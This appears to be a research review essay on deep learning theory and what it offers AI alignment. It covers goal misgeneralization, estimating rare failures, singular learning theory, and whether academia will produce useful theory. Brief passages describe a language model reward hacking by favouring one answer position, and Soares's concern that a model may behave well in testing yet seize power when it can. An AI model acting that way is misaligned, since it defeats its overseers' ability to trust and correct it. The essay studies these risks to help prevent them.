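*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still dodged the enemies, so it had kept its skills while pursuing something other than the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

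Scores in this game can be misleading. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but someone would have to suspect the problem already to try this easy remedy.

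It is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but their agents generally favoured shape over colour.

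Brown and Young trained 108 agents, most of them on one goal and then another, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Assigning each object one score per agent correctly predicted the agent's choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Agents often kept their first goal after training on the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common.

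They then built a model with a few variables that roughly represent how much an agent values each feature, and simulated how training would change them. They report that the model predicts agents' choices well from the training history alone, including for unfamiliar kinds of training. Such predictions are much closer to what alignment researchers need than a bound on average error, but so far the model covers only agents in small mazes.

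Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to favour that position instead of working out the answer. Most of the theory in earlier sections also assumes a fixed set of examples, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning the model's actions affect which data it sees next.

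### Rare, severe failures

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million queries, a tester needs about 3 million random queries without a failure. A compression bound needs about a billion training examples without a failure, even for a network that fits into 1,440 bits, because the examples must rule out every bad network that fits into that many bits. Double descent curves average over all inputs, so a rare catastrophic failure hardly affects them. Even a perfect kernel theory would help only after someone had found the dangerous input.

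The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate such probabilities without sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how a network's weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, one layer at a time. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The next layer adds up many such outputs, so we can calculate the means and covariances of its inputs too, and repeat this for each later layer. For greater accuracy, the method also tracks cumulants, which describe how a distribution departs from a normal one.

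For random networks of fixed depth and width $n$, Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, at least when the required accuracy is high. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower, but with eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

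To test their method on rare events, they estimated how often an output unit's input exceeds a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs through the network. For events rarer than 1 in 5,695, random sampling with that much computation is less accurate than guessing a probability of zero. The new method's typical error was below 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000.

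This work builds directly on academic theory. Earlier researchers had worked out how to pass means and covariances through a network, and Wu and colleagues extended the calculation to higher cumulants. Most theory of wide networks fixes an input and averages over random weights, but Wu and colleagues instead asked about one particular network and all the inputs it might receive, which is what safety depends on.

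The method's guarantees hold only for networks with random weights, and its inputs are normally distributed random numbers. Training gives the weights structure that the calculation leaves out, and nobody can write a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. If it succeeds, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training data.

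### Singular learning theory

None of the three programs reveals much about how data shape a network's internal mechanisms. We can measure the length of a compressed network without knowing what it computes. In a lazy network, training does not change the features. Abbe and colleagues' work on staircase functions follows features as they form, but only for target functions the theorist already knows.

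Some alignment researchers therefore prefer singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades. It studies the shape of the loss around a network's trained parameters. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

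The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $m$ is a whole number that matters less. With two parameters and a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second parameter is free and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\frac12$. A loss of $w_1^4$ gives $\lambda=\frac14$. A network with $d$ parameters has a coefficient of $d/2$ if the data determine all of them, and less if some can vary freely. The coefficient therefore measures complexity without simply counting parameters.

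#### Simple solutions that nobody intended

The theory's main results describe Bayesian learning, which gives more weight to parameter settings that fit the data. After $n$ examples, the logarithm of a region's weight is approximately

$$-nL-\lambda\ln n,$$

apart from a constant that is the same for all regions, where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a coefficient 100 lower. Bayesian learning then prefers the simpler, less accurate solution until $n/\ln n$ reaches 10,000, which takes about 117,000 examples.

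Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that the more accurate solution might be the behaviour developers want, and the simpler one a shortcut that mostly looks the same. Even if the training data specify the right behaviour perfectly, a learner might settle on the shortcut for part of training. They argue that alignment researchers therefore need to understand how patterns in the data shape the loss, how the loss shapes the network's mechanisms, and how those mechanisms determine its behaviour in new situations.

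In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use the theory to control which solution a network learns. They trained small transformers to recognize correctly nested strings of brackets, such as (()()). The training data left out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting. Only the omitted strings show which rule it learned. The 100 networks averaged 31% accuracy on those strings, and most had learned to count.

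Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the coefficient of each solution, then added examples meant to make one solution more complex. When they added strings that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 retrained networks learned to count. Another set of strings, meant to make counting more complex, raised average accuracy on the omitted strings to 50%. But that set lowered the coefficients of both solutions, and lowered the one for nesting more, so it worked for a reason they hadn't predicted.

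Impressively, they changed the networks' behaviour on unfamiliar strings using only examples on which both rules agree. Still, someone might have guessed these results without any geometry. A string whose only fault is two extra brackets at the end gives good practice in counting. The second set consisted mostly of strings that close brackets too early, which are easy to reject by checking the nesting.

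They also showed that, in a language model with 3 million parameters, training data can control the induction circuit, a known mechanism for continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. When they ignored the training tokens that their measurements linked most strongly to this circuit, it hardly formed, and when they quadrupled those tokens' weight, it formed sooner.

#### Measurements on larger language models

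Nobody can calculate $V(\varepsilon)$ directly for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers estimate the coefficient by adding noise to gradient descent, keeping the parameters near their trained values, and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, did this for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The theory predicts that networks with larger coefficients need more bits per parameter, and the team found that such networks had to store their weights more precisely to keep the loss from rising too far. Over much of training, the relationship was nearly linear ($R^2$ about 0.98). This result is encouraging, but the estimates depend on the sampling settings, and nobody knows the true coefficients of models this large.

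Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked the method against a mechanism they had identified independently. They had switched off components of Pythia-1B and observed the effect to find which of the 144 help it close brackets. The standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimates no longer described the trained model.

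With a different sampling method, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between a component's estimated coefficient and the effect of switching it off. For brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the mechanism, the correlation was only 0.16. Close to the trained weights, nearly all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The main correction beyond curvature was typically about 0.03% of the total, so curvature alone, an older and simpler measure, would have given almost the same answer in this test.

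Other researchers have gone further in scale. Ji and colleagues cite a September 2026 study by Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who used related methods to reduce biases in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.)

#### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian learning?

The main objection to singular learning theory is that it describes Bayesian learning, which isn't how developers train networks. A Bayesian learner compares all parameter settings at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, and Wang and Murfet write that the link between the two "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

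Part of the reply is experimental. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and others in which small transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized and later moved to a more complex one that memorized. The Bayesian formula predicts this order as data accumulate. Wang and Murfet regard their own successful interventions as further evidence.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that, with reasonable training settings, stochastic gradient descent eventually settles into a local distribution that resembles a softened version of the Bayesian posterior, limited to the parameters the algorithm can easily reach.

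Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied what noisy gradient descent does after reaching zero loss. For example, the loss $x_1^4x_2^2$ is zero along both axes. The coefficient is $\frac12$ on the horizontal axis, away from the crossing, and $\frac14$ on the vertical axis. Parameters that start on the horizontal axis drift towards the crossing, because the valley gets wider there, and then stay on the vertical axis, where the coefficient is lower. Larsson's analysis suggests that the same drift towards lower coefficients occurs for a very broad class of smooth losses.

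However, the analysis assumes the noise is equally strong in all directions, and it excludes ReLU networks because their loss isn't smooth enough. Larsson also hasn't proved that noisy gradient descent converges to the process the analysis describes.

Neither result covers which rule a network learns when the possible rules lie in separate valleys of the loss, and that choice matters most for alignment. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe where training settles locally, and Larsson's parameters can move only along connected paths of zero loss. A network that counts brackets and one that checks their nesting may have no such path between them. Which rule a network learns can then depend on its starting weights and the early part of training, even if training favors low coefficients within each valley.

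## Can alignment researchers rely on academia for the theory they need?

Alignment researchers could leave deep learning theory to universities and work on something else. Whether that is wise depends on whether academics will produce theory that is useful for alignment, and produce it in time.

### The case for leaving it to academia

Academics who work on AI greatly outnumber alignment researchers. They also have government funding, students, and senior colleagues who can train newcomers. Members of the effective altruism movement, which has paid for much of the research on alignment, usually look for problems that few others work on. If academics will develop the theory anyway, an alignment researcher who joins them adds little.

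A rough calculation shows how large academia's contribution could be. Suppose 90,000 academics work on AI, and 1% of their work happens to be relevant to alignment. If this work is only a fifth as useful as work aimed directly at the problem, it equals the output of 180 alignment researchers. Around 2020, when only about a hundred researchers published on alignment in a year, a member of the movement made a similar estimate and concluded that academia's contribution was of at least the same order of magnitude as the movement's own.

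The result depends heavily on the discount for work with a different aim. Critics replied that people with other aims will rarely help with the core problems of alignment. One critic thought the wrong motive might reduce the value of the work by anywhere from 10% to 98%, which in the example above leaves between 810 and 18 researchers.

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on mathematical foundations for safe AI, leaves deep learning to others for a different reason. She told Will Petillo in an interview that her research program is about learning and goal-directed behaviour in general, in humans and future AI as well as today's networks. She doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody has a good theory of why it works. Older methods such as support vector machines have an essentially complete theory, but nobody can describe the set of functions that neural networks learn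 so well from real data. Kosoy hopes others will eventually work this out so that she can build the answer into her own theory.

She hopes academics will develop this theory but doesn't predict that they will. According to *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, her program has more open problems than researchers, so anyone who left it for deep learning theory would be hard to replace. She also expected dangerous AI to be several decades away, which would leave others plenty of time.

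Academics who don't work on alignment have made some discoveries that seem relevant to it. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* mentions a study from Max Tegmark's lab that found evidence that networks learn discrete skills one at a time, usually starting with the most useful. The usefulness of these skills seems to follow a power law, which would explain why loss does too. If theorists could predict which skills a larger model will gain, developers could prepare for the dangerous ones.

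Alignment researchers can also define a problem themselves and rely on academics to solve parts of it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks its work on estimating a network's average output would suit this well. Once ARC has a method for one kind of network, academics who know other kinds well can extend the method to those networks.

### Do academics work on the right questions?

Jesse Hoogland, a co-author of *You Are What You Eat*, wrote a sequence of LessWrong posts in 2023 partly to discourage alignment researchers from wasting time on standard learning theory. Hoogland argues that theorists compete to improve on each other's vacuous bounds, which serve mainly as "political benchmarks". A theorist can show progress by proving a tighter bound than the last one, even if we learn nothing from either about a network that people use.

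Hoogland's criticism goes well beyond bounds. One famous theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but Hoogland objects that results like this don't establish how efficiently. Other theorems show that deep networks can represent certain functions much more efficiently than shallow ones, but theorists made up those functions for the purpose. Hoogland also thinks theorists oversell robustness to noise, the idea behind sharpness, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds. On the tangent kernel, Hoogland tells readers to get over it.

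The experiments described earlier support much of this. The spectral-norm bound ranked networks worse than chance, and several bounds grew with the training set. But Hoogland is too critical of the work on robustness to noise, since sharpness ranked about three quarters of the pairs of networks correctly. Hoogland preferred singular learning theory. One commenter replied that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and that singular learning theory was further from doing so than the tangent kernel.

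Some theorists agree that academic incentives are a problem. Simon and colleagues, most of whom work at universities or research institutes, warn newcomers that the conference system "tends to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity". They recommend frequent experiments and simple explanations, and admit that this advice won't maximize anyone's citations in the short term. They also describe pressure to add an engineering benefit to scientific papers, and say that doing so usually weakens the science and hardly affects practice.

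These incentives might explain why theorists spent several years refining norm-based bounds before Nagarajan and Kolter checked whether the bounds shrank with more data. But Zhang and colleagues' paper on random labels won a prize, and it consisted mostly of simple experiments.

### Could a science of AI make things worse?

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that humanity has little chance of aligning smarter-than-human AI without a science of how such systems think. But he sees a danger in developing that science, because it would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment.

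Soares expects the inside of a trained model to be a mess of tricks and coincidences. Anyone who understands the mess well enough to change the model's goals can also see where the model is inefficient or makes mistakes. Soares guesses that these faults are easier to spot, so capabilities would improve first and alignment would always lag behind.

A theory could also fail when people most need it. Newton's mechanics predicted almost everything astronomers could measure, but it would be badly wrong for a probe travelling close to the speed of light. Similarly, a theory might predict a model's behaviour correctly in every laboratory test and fail once the model has a real chance to seize power. Soares would therefore prefer to stop building more powerful AI. For him, "Make AI a science again" is only a fallback, and it requires some way to prevent the science from causing a catastrophe first.

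If Soares is right, whether researchers publish the theory matters more than whether they work in academia or alignment. μP, the clearest practical success so far, fits this worry because it helps developers train large models more cheaply. But developers have made little use of the rest of the theory, so it can't have sped them up much. Some theory may also help safety more than capabilities. For example, a better estimate of how often a model fails catastrophically doesn't obviously make the model more powerful.

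One commenter objected that progress on capabilities can be necessary for progress on control. The Wright brothers spent years improving their gliders and correcting the published data on aerodynamics, and they solved steering once the gliders flew well enough.

### The case for "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues published the most detailed recent defence of deep learning theory in April 2026. Arthur Jacot, who helped introduce the tangent kernel, is one of the 14 authors. The project began at a retreat funded by the AI company Imbue. Imbue's *Learning Mechanics* explains that the company wants engineers to be able to predict how AI systems will turn out, which it believes would make the systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolize.

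The theory that Simon and colleagues expect, which they call learning mechanics, would describe the training process much as physics describes motion. It would predict average behaviour and summary statistics such as the loss, instead of proving limits on the worst case. They give five reasons to think such a theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
2. Networks become easier to analyse in limits such as infinite width.
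3. Some summary statistics follow simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws.
4. Theorists can work out the effect of hyperparameters such as the learning rate separately from the rest of training.
5. Very different networks often behave alike.

The tiny network $f(x)=abx$ is an example of an exact solution. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal and small, and the correct slope is $s$, then with very small training steps the slope $p=ab$ grows at the rate

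$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p(s-p).$$

Starting from 0.001, the slope takes about 1.3 units of time to get halfway to a target of 3, and about 3.5 to get halfway to a target of 1. Under suitable assumptions, a deep network without nonlinear functions learns each pattern in its data this way, so it learns strong patterns before weak ones. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

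The "edge of stability" is an empirical law that theorists have partly explained. Suppose the loss is $\frac12 sw^2$, where $s$ is the curvature, or sharpness. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta s$. If $\eta$ is 0.01, a sharpness of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so $w$ changes sign at each step but shrinks towards zero. A sharpness of 250 gives −1.5, so the swings grow. The boundary is at $2/\eta$, which is 200 here. When researchers train real networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. The swings stay bounded because they push the weights towards regions of lower sharpness. Theorists can predict this part of the process quite accurately, but they can't yet explain why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

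Evidence that different networks behave alike is also suggestive. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models seem to represent things more similarly as they improve, but the finding depends on how researchers measure similarity.

#### What it would do for safety

Simon and colleagues argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also want to support mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Researchers in this field often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A theory of training might show when this is true and how such mechanisms form.

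Simon and colleagues compare deep learning to the steam engine, which engineers built before physicists had a theory of heat. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses the same comparison to argue that preventing disasters requires scientific understanding. Both see a need for a theory, but they disagree about which tools to use.

Simon and colleagues concede that theorists are far from explaining large language models, but argue that partial theories can already be useful. Some people object that only a model's behaviour matters. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning needs its own physics (learning mechanics), biology (interpretability) and psychology (the study of a model's goals and personality). This is a fair reply, but it means that learning mechanics would be the furthest of the three from the questions about goals that alignment researchers care about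 most.

### A critic changes his mind, in part

LawrenceC, who wrote *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, responded on LessWrong with *Quick Paper Review*. LawrenceC thinks Simon and colleagues make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. So far, researchers have mainly used learning mechanics to explain facts they already knew. It also doesn't aim to uncover the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it could not be used to audit one. LawrenceC thinks that even if the program succeeded, it would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning.

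One commenter argued instead that if such sophisticated theory has so little to do with the most advanced models, much of what matters must lie in the data, and theorists should study that. LawrenceC replied that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that a theory must take into account what the network is asked to learn. Moreover, much simpler mathematics had been more productive. Toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, led to interpretability methods that at least one leading AI company uses in production.

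In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob compared today's theory to physics before the Second World War. A physicist who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth had only scattered results, such as an exact account of the hydrogen atom and a rough formula for the light from hot objects. None of them explained the sun, but physicists later explained it by improving and combining results like these.

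LawrenceC answered that physicists of that time already knew much more about the sun than theorists know about deep learning. They knew what it was made of, that its energy came from turning hydrogen into helium, and how a star's brightness depends on its mass. Scaling laws resemble the relation between brightness and mass, but nobody has a comparable account of how training produces intelligent behaviour. LawrenceC thought a closer parallel was Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the 19th century that the sun was about 20 million years old, although biologists thought evolution needed hundreds of millions of years. More work on classical physics would not have corrected Kelvin's figure, because the answer depended on discoveries nobody had made yet.

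That is a good argument against putting more effort into the same methods, but a weaker one against relying on academia, since the people who made the missing discoveries were mostly academic physicists.

In the same exchange, LawrenceC calls for much more investment in theory, but complains that academics responded to the failure of classical learning theory by lowering their ambitions until the work became uninteresting. Anyone who hopes to explain large parts of deep learning should be able to name a new insight that earlier theorists lacked. LawrenceC thinks singular learning theory and ARC's work meet this standard. Vaintrob replied that the supposed insights of singular learning theory were much older, standard ideas.

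*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* appeared three days after the review. In it, LawrenceC gives more credit to the work on very wide networks and now recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers, but still considers a theory of why networks generalize, and of which features they learn, "far from established". When a commenter doubted that μP could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, LawrenceC agreed that μP by itself is not relevant to safety. It matters in this debate as evidence that theorists can produce something that works. The retraction therefore makes academic theory look more productive, but not much more useful for alignment.

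### Who produced the main results?

Theorists in the three programs set out to explain average error on a fixed distribution, not to predict a model's goals or its rarest failures, which is what alignment researchers need. The programs are therefore weak evidence about whether academics could make such predictions if they tried. It is more worrying that ten years of work on bounds have not settled why networks generalize, which was the theorists' own question. They did much better on simpler systems, such as kernel regression and linear models.

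Theorists were also good at finding their own field's mistakes. They showed that the standard bounds could not explain generalization and that the neural tangent kernel left out feature learning. But many of the researchers who published the main results didn't work at universities.

| Result | Year | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Networks can memorize random labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 2016 | Mostly Google, with MIT and Berkeley |
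| Non-vacuous bounds for overparameterized networks (Dziugaite and Roy) | 2017 | Universities |
| Neural tangent kernel (Jacot and colleagues) | 2018 | Universities |
| Mean-field limit of two-layer networks (Mei and colleagues) | 2018 | Stanford |
| Double descent curve (Belkin and colleagues) | 2018 | Universities |
| Norm-based bounds can grow with more data (Nagarajan and Kolter) | 2019 | Carnegie Mellon; Kolter also at Bosch |
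| Comparison of over 40 complexity measures (Jiang and colleagues) | 2019 | Google |
| Double descent in deep networks (Nakkiran and colleagues) | 2019 | Harvard and OpenAI |
| Scaling rules behind μP (Yang and Hu) | 2020 | Microsoft |
| μP on a GPT-3-sized model (*Tensor Programs V*) | 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| "Chinchilla" scaling laws | 2022 | DeepMind |
| Estimating a random network's average output without sampling (Wu and colleagues) | 2026 | Alignment Research Center |

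University researchers introduced most of the basic ideas. Company researchers did more of the work that required thousands of training runs or very large models, and they turned theory into tools that engineers use. Because companies published this work, others could build on it, as Yang did with Google Brain's research. So anyone who relied on "academia" for deep learning theory also relied on companies to publish their research.

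### What has changed since then?

Simon and colleagues are optimistic partly because researchers can record every weight and gradient as a network trains, and can repeat an experiment as often as they like. But doing so requires the model, its training data and enough computing power, and academics have none of these for the most advanced models.

Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet use a model's training data and design to reliably predict its scaling law, which describes how fast its loss falls with scale. Theorists outside the leading companies who find such a theory can't test it on the most advanced models without knowing what data and design the companies used. Companies may also have reasons of the kind Soares describes to keep this information secret, since it could help others build more powerful AI.

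Academics can still study open models such as Pythia. If large and small networks behave alike as Simon and colleagues describe, much of what academics learn from these models will apply to closed ones. But some of the behaviour that worries alignment researchers may appear only in more capable models, and academics can't check that without access to them.

#### Less time

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve in the next decade. These include predicting the exponents in scaling laws and giving a precise definition of the features that networks learn. A decade may be too long for alignment researchers to wait, because OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

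OpenAI may miss its target, but academic theory has been slow even when it succeeded. Four years passed between the first work on feature learning in very wide networks and the test of μP on a large language model. Someone who expects AI to automate research on OpenAI's schedule can't take much comfort from Kosoy's hope that others will eventually explain deep learning. Alignment researchers would also have little time to develop their own theory, so the short timeline is a reason to look for faster ways of working as well as to distrust universities.

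#### Proofs written by AI

AI may produce this theory faster than academia. AI systems can now prove major theorems, so they can probably also prove many of the results that learning theorists work on, such as tighter generalization bounds or theorems with weaker conditions on a network's width.

Better AI provers won't help much if people use them to prove the wrong theorems. A computer can check that a proof is correct, but not that its assumptions describe a real network. The early theorems about gradient descent, for example, were correct but required networks far wider than anyone could build. If Hoogland is right that theorists use bounds mainly to outdo each other, AI could just produce more such bounds. Checking whether a mathematical definition captures what it means for a network to have a goal is also much harder than checking a proof.

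A commenter on *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* makes a similar point about plans to automate alignment research, asking who is thinking hard about what the automated researchers should do. Automation makes choosing questions more important relative to proving theorems, a skill that was one of academia's main advantages. Alignment researchers could therefore gain more from defining problems carefully, as ARC does, than from learning to prove difficult theorems.

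Simon and colleagues doubted in April that AI working alone would suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expected expert humans to stay involved. The first prediction looks less certain as AI gets better at mathematics. But they also argued that people who want to oversee AI systems need a theory humans can understand, unless they are willing to trust the systems to oversee themselves, and that argument still holds.

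#### Paying academics to work on alignment

If academic work is less useful for alignment mainly because academics have other aims, funders can try to change those aims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists learning theory as a research area of its Alignment Project. AISI wants researchers to find out which factors shape what a model learns, and to turn them into "levers of control". It also lists hidden optimisers and misspecified rewards among the dangers. Those problems are much closer to the needs of alignment researchers than the average test error that theorists focused on after 2016.

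A theorist with a public grant can choose a more relevant question, but still needs a company's permission to test the answer on its most advanced models.
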